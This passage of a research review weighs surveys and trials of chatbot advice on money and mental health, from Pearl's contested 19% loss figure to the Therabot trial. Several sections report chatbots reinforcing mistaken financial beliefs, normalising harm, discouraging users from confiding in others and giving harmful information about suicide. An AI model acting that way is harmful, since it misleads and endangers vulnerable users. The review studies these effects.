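About 39 of the 134 said the advice had hurt them, 52 said it had helped and 43 said it had made no difference. The 39 are 8% of the people who had asked a chatbot about money and 2% of everyone in the survey. (These counts are approximate because Harris weights its answers to match the population.)

With only 134 people, the margin of error on the 29% is about eight percentage points either way. The sample is also too small to show that the advice helped more people than it hurt. If the 91 people who reported an effect had been equally likely to report help or harm, a gap of 13 or more would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

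Harris asked only about the most recent occasion, so the 39 exclude anyone who lost money on an earlier occasion but not on the latest one. The survey offered three outcomes and did not ask about amounts, so a $20 bank fee counts the same as a lost pension. Most people did something else before acting, such as asking follow-up questions (36%) or looking online (29%). Only 20% acted straight away, and 9% talked to a financial adviser. A loss could have come from the chatbot's advice, something the person read afterwards or bad luck.

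Users may also blame reasonable advice for a loss caused by a falling market, or never notice a loss caused by bad advice. Only 9% of NerdWallet's users said that a chatbot had given them inaccurate information. Experts who grade financial answers find faults far more often, so users probably miss many errors.

#### Pearl.com's 19%

A widely reported survey from 2025 suggests greater harm, but it is unclear which group its central figure describes. Pearl.com, which sells access to human experts, announced that 19% had lost at least $100 by following financial advice from AI. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) reports that 20% of people had acted on such advice and 19% of people had lost money as a result. The headline of Kessel's *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI* (2025) applies the 19% only to those who took the advice, while the summary below it applies the figure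 to all Americans.

The two readings differ by a factor of five. Among 1,000 people, 200 would have acted on the advice. If 19% of those 200 lost at least $100, that is 38 people, or 3.8% of everyone. If 19% of everyone did, that is 190 people, or 95% of those who acted, which is hard to believe and would be unlike the results of any other survey. The smaller figure is closer to NerdWallet's 2%.

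Even the smaller figure depends on a loose definition, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as bad advice and Pearl didn't ask how they had lost the money. A tax penalty, a purchase they regretted and a fall in the price of Bitcoin would all count. Pearl also benefits commercially if people conclude they need a human expert. NerdWallet has a similar but weaker interest, because it earns money from financial companies when people use its site to compare products.

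#### People who report both help and mistakes

Credit Karma, a personal finance company owned by Intuit, surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2025. Coacci (2025), in *80% of Gen Z and millennials are turning to AI*, reports that two-thirds of those who had used AI for financial advice had followed it, and 80% of the people who followed it said it had helped. But more than half of all the users said they had made a poor decision or a mistake because of it.

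Many users must have reported both that the advice helped and that they made a mistake. Out of 100 users, about 67 followed the advice, and 53 of those said it helped. If more than 50 reported a mistake, and only people who followed the advice could have, at least 36 of the 67 reported both.

NerdWallet's results don't show this overlap because each person had to choose one outcome for one occasion. Someone who asks about money every week for a year could easily get both a useful budget and a bad share tip. Because of this overlap, a headline that reports only the 80% or only the "more than half" is misleading.

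### People who say a chatbot made them feel worse

Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports one of the few large surveys that asked about suicide. The charity commissioned a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 or over in autumn 2025, and about 740 of them had used a chatbot for their mental health. The table converts some of the percentages into approximate numbers of people. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

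| What users said | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| It gave useful information about managing suicidal thoughts | 21% | 155 |
| It helped them avoid a possible mental health crisis | 20% | 148 |
| It gave harmful information about suicide | 11% | 81 |
| It triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis | 11% | 81 |
| It triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 9% | 67 |

These are the users' own judgements, and some are hard to accept at face value. Psychosis is rare, so 11% is surprisingly high. Danish clinicians noted worsened delusions linked to chatbots in only 0.02% of their psychiatric patients, though they record far too few cases.

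Careless answers may explain part of the difference, because they inflate rare outcomes proportionally more than common ones. Suppose 5% of the 740 users, or 37 people, ticked boxes without reading and chose each box half the time. They would add about 18 people to every row. That is more than a quarter of the 67 who reported self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but only an eighth of those who said a chatbot had helped them avoid a crisis.

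BACP's *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI* describes a survey in which 19% of therapists said that children had received harmful mental health advice from AI. This can't be converted into a share of children, because each therapist may see dozens of children.

#### Users with and without suicidal thoughts

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey with more precise questions, covered a higher-risk group of 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for support. Of these, 71% were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason for using AI, given by 62%, was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. The woman who calls herself a weight on everyone may therefore have people who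 would listen, but still tell only the assistant.

About 75% said the conversations were often helpful or a relief, and 3% said they were often harmful or made things worse. People who had thought about suicide in the past year reported similar benefits to the others, but more reliance on the chatbot and more harmful experiences.

The researchers also asked about specific chatbot behaviours, such as treating something harmful as normal, discouraging the user from talking to others or reinforcing an unfounded belief. Overall, 54% had experienced at least one. The share was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among those with them and 90% (19 of 21 people) among those who had been in hospital for their mental health in the past year. How often someone used AI made no detectable difference.

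This could mean that chatbots behave worse with the people at greatest risk, perhaps because those people say things that are harder to answer. It could also mean that people who feel worse remember the conversations more negatively. Varadarajan and colleagues can't separate the two explanations because they had users' memories of the conversations but not the transcripts.

Their findings on referrals are more useful to developers. Most people (89%) had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved. But people who saw more of these suggestions were no more likely to contact a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). By contrast, suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone the user trusted.

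The interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit, and chatbots may show more referrals to people who are too distressed to act on them, so this result doesn't prove that helpline messages fail. Still, developers have published no evidence that their banners lead to calls, which is a reason to test a message that also names a friend or relative.

People at higher risk also had a weaker preference for being referred to someone else. The researchers asked participants to rank six replies to an explicit statement of suicidal intent. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that gave crisis resources or connected the user to a person, but those with two or more signs of risk had almost no preference between such replies and ones that kept the conversation going.

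Researchers can use chat histories instead of relying on what users remember. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) matched 187,093 conversations from 766 people to their scores on a depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms confided in ChatGPT more and used it more for support, especially late at night, but ChatGPT did not refer them to professionals more often. These associations don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more depressed.

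The language in the chats was also a poor guide to who was depressed. Given one person above the threshold for depression and one below it, a model trained on the language would correctly identify the one above it 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Experiments with financial advice

Randomly assigning advice can separate its effect from the kind of person who seeks it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a randomized experiment from spring 2024 with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their choice. Half saw a risky, concentrated portfolio and half saw a cautious, diversified one. Participants received a bonus that depended on how their chosen portfolio performed.

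After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, but only about halfway. The researchers placed each final portfolio on a scale where 0 is the cautious recommendation and 1 is the risky one. On average, the two groups were 0.37 apart, so about 37% of the difference in the advice showed up in people's choices.

Suppose one assistant tells the man with the inheritance to put 80% of his $60,000 in shares and another tells him 40%. The recommendations differ by $24,000. If he responded like the average participant, his choice would differ by about

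$24,000 × 0.37 ≈ $8,900,

depending on which assistant he happened to ask. Bad advice therefore does less damage than it would if people followed it exactly, but good advice does less good too. The lifetime gains that Choukhmane and colleagues simulated assume that people follow all of it.

The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably improving their expected return for that risk. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation did not detectably change how closely people followed it. This is mildly reassuring, since language models can write a persuasive explanation for a poor portfolio, but participants read one fixed paragraph and couldn't ask questions.

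In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants had a chance to win a real £97 lottery prize and decided how much of it they would keep and how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people decided, but each group had at most 150 people, too few to detect a small effect. The result doesn't contradict the Korean one, because most people probably know how generous they want to be, whereas someone choosing among 11 pension products may have no firm view.

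Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to compare how customers responded to advice from AI alone and to AI advice that a banker had checked. According to HEC Paris, customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, and the banker didn't necessarily make it worse. The AI was a specialised system, so the size of the effect may not apply to ChatGPT. But the result suggests that people are more reluctant to follow AI advice when no human is involved, which may limit the harm from general-purpose assistants.

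#### Correcting a mistaken belief, or strengthening it

An assistant can also affect people's finances by changing what they believe. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, asked American workers to rate, from −100 to 100, how much they agreed with ten common misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts the market. The study then focused on the misconception each person held most strongly.

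In the main experiment, the researchers assigned people at random to one of four tasks:

- talking to a chatbot with instructions to correct the belief
- discussing the belief with a chatbot that had no such instructions
- writing down their own reasons for the belief
- defining some unrelated financial terms

The corrective chatbot reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by about 49 points more than the unrelated task did. The chatbot without corrective instructions had no detectable effect on average, but agreement rose by at least five points for 27.6% of its users, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task and about 20% of those who wrote down their reasons. So for roughly one person in six, discussing the belief with this chatbot strengthened it when the unrelated task would not have.

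When the researchers asked the model, GPT-4o, the same question five times, it sometimes agreed with a misconception and sometimes disagreed. Newer models may challenge mistakes more often. But people who ask ChatGPT about an investment idea rarely tell it to change their minds, so the chatbot without corrective instructions is closer to ordinary use.

The benefit of the corrective chatbot is less certain than the 49 points suggest. Only the people who used it had a conversation of several turns, so the length of the exchange may have mattered as well as the chatbot's instructions. The researchers also dropped people from this group who had sent fewer than three relevant messages. They excluded 24% of the group, compared with 1% of the people who used the other chatbot, and those who remained may have been more open to persuasion. The finding that beliefs became stronger doesn't have this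 problem, because the three groups it is based on lost hardly anyone.

In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, the correction lasted at least ten days. In a third, it was much weaker when the chatbot's arguments were too simple for the person. The researchers measured beliefs in every experiment but never checked what people did with their money, and someone who stops believing that past performance predicts the market may still buy last year's best fund.

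### Trials of chatbots for mental health

People seem more willing to act on personal advice than on financial advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, mostly researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. Yet they had no lasting improvement in well-being compared with people who had chatted casually. The 75% is self-reported, and some may have been planning to do the same thing anyway.

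The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot had better results. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team had trained on expert-written dialogues. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and could continue for another four. The control group of 104 had no access during those eight weeks.

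Symptoms of depression fell by 51% and symptoms of anxiety by 31% among Therabot users, according to Digital Health Insights. These figures compare users with their own earlier scores, and many people improve without treatment, so the chatbot's effect is smaller than the full drop.

Safety in the Therabot trial depended partly on staff, who read every reply after the chatbot had sent it and contacted participants to correct bad ones, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, a total of 28 interventions for about 106 users in at most eight weeks. The trial is therefore evidence for a specialised chatbot monitored by staff, and the researchers caution against using such tools unsupervised.

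A later pilot of a wellness chatbot needed less intervention. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that nobody needed a call. Participants' depression and anxiety improved, but the pilot had no control group, so the improvement may have had other causes.

#### A trial that included ChatGPT

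In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for three weeks. Another 44 people used a therapy chatbot app, and 43 used neither. Depression scores on a standard questionnaire fell by similar amounts in both chatbot groups, and by significantly more than in the group that used neither.

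The result for ChatGPT is fragile. The researchers compared ChatGPT with no chatbot on four measures and found a significant difference on only one. That difference had a *p*-value of 0.02, which a simple correction for four comparisons would raise to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A second depression scale showed no significant change. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do.

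Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents, but with 60 ChatGPT users, the true rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, the group most likely to have an incident. The depression questionnaire includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, but the researchers analysed only total scores, so changes in sleep, appetite and energy could have hidden a change in suicidal thoughts.

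#### Benefits that fade

Short trials may make chatbots look more useful than they are. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants. The meta-analysis found small reductions in depression and anxiety that peaked at about eight weeks, and no substantial effect three months later. Most of those chatbots were probably much simpler than current ones, so the result is better evidence about the limits of short trials than about today's assistants.

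Newer models can produce the same pattern. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. Over a month, the relationship-seeking chatbots slightly improved people's mood during conversations, but the effect weakened with repeated use, and there was no lasting benefit. A survey given right after a conversation would have missed both the weakening and the lack of lasting benefit.

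### How large a trial of suicide risk would have to be

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a general-purpose assistant and measured suicidal thoughts as a separate outcome. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that trials of mental health chatbots also tend to exclude people in acute danger.

Deaths are out of reach for trials of this size. Suppose all 106 people who used Therabot had been at high risk, and that three or four in every hundred such people die by suicide within two years. The expected number of deaths in eight weeks would be

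106 × 0.035 × 8/104 ≈ 0.3.

The trial would probably have recorded no deaths even if Therabot had doubled the risk.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here, *p* is the average share of people with the outcome across the two groups, and *d* is the difference between the groups. If an assistant cut the yearly death rate among high-risk people by a fifth, from 1.75% to 1.4%, a one-year trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to detect the difference. Suicidal thoughts are much more common. If 30% of the control group had them and an assistant cut that to 24%, a trial would need about 900 people in each group, and its total sample would be smaller than the one Luettgau and colleagues recruited.

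Such a trial would be affordable, but it would have the same problem as the Therabot trial. Researchers would have to step in when participants were in danger, giving them help that an ordinary ChatGPT user might not get. The trial could measure whether an assistant with good human backup reduces suicidal thoughts, but it would probably underestimate the harm the same assistant could do to someone using it alone.
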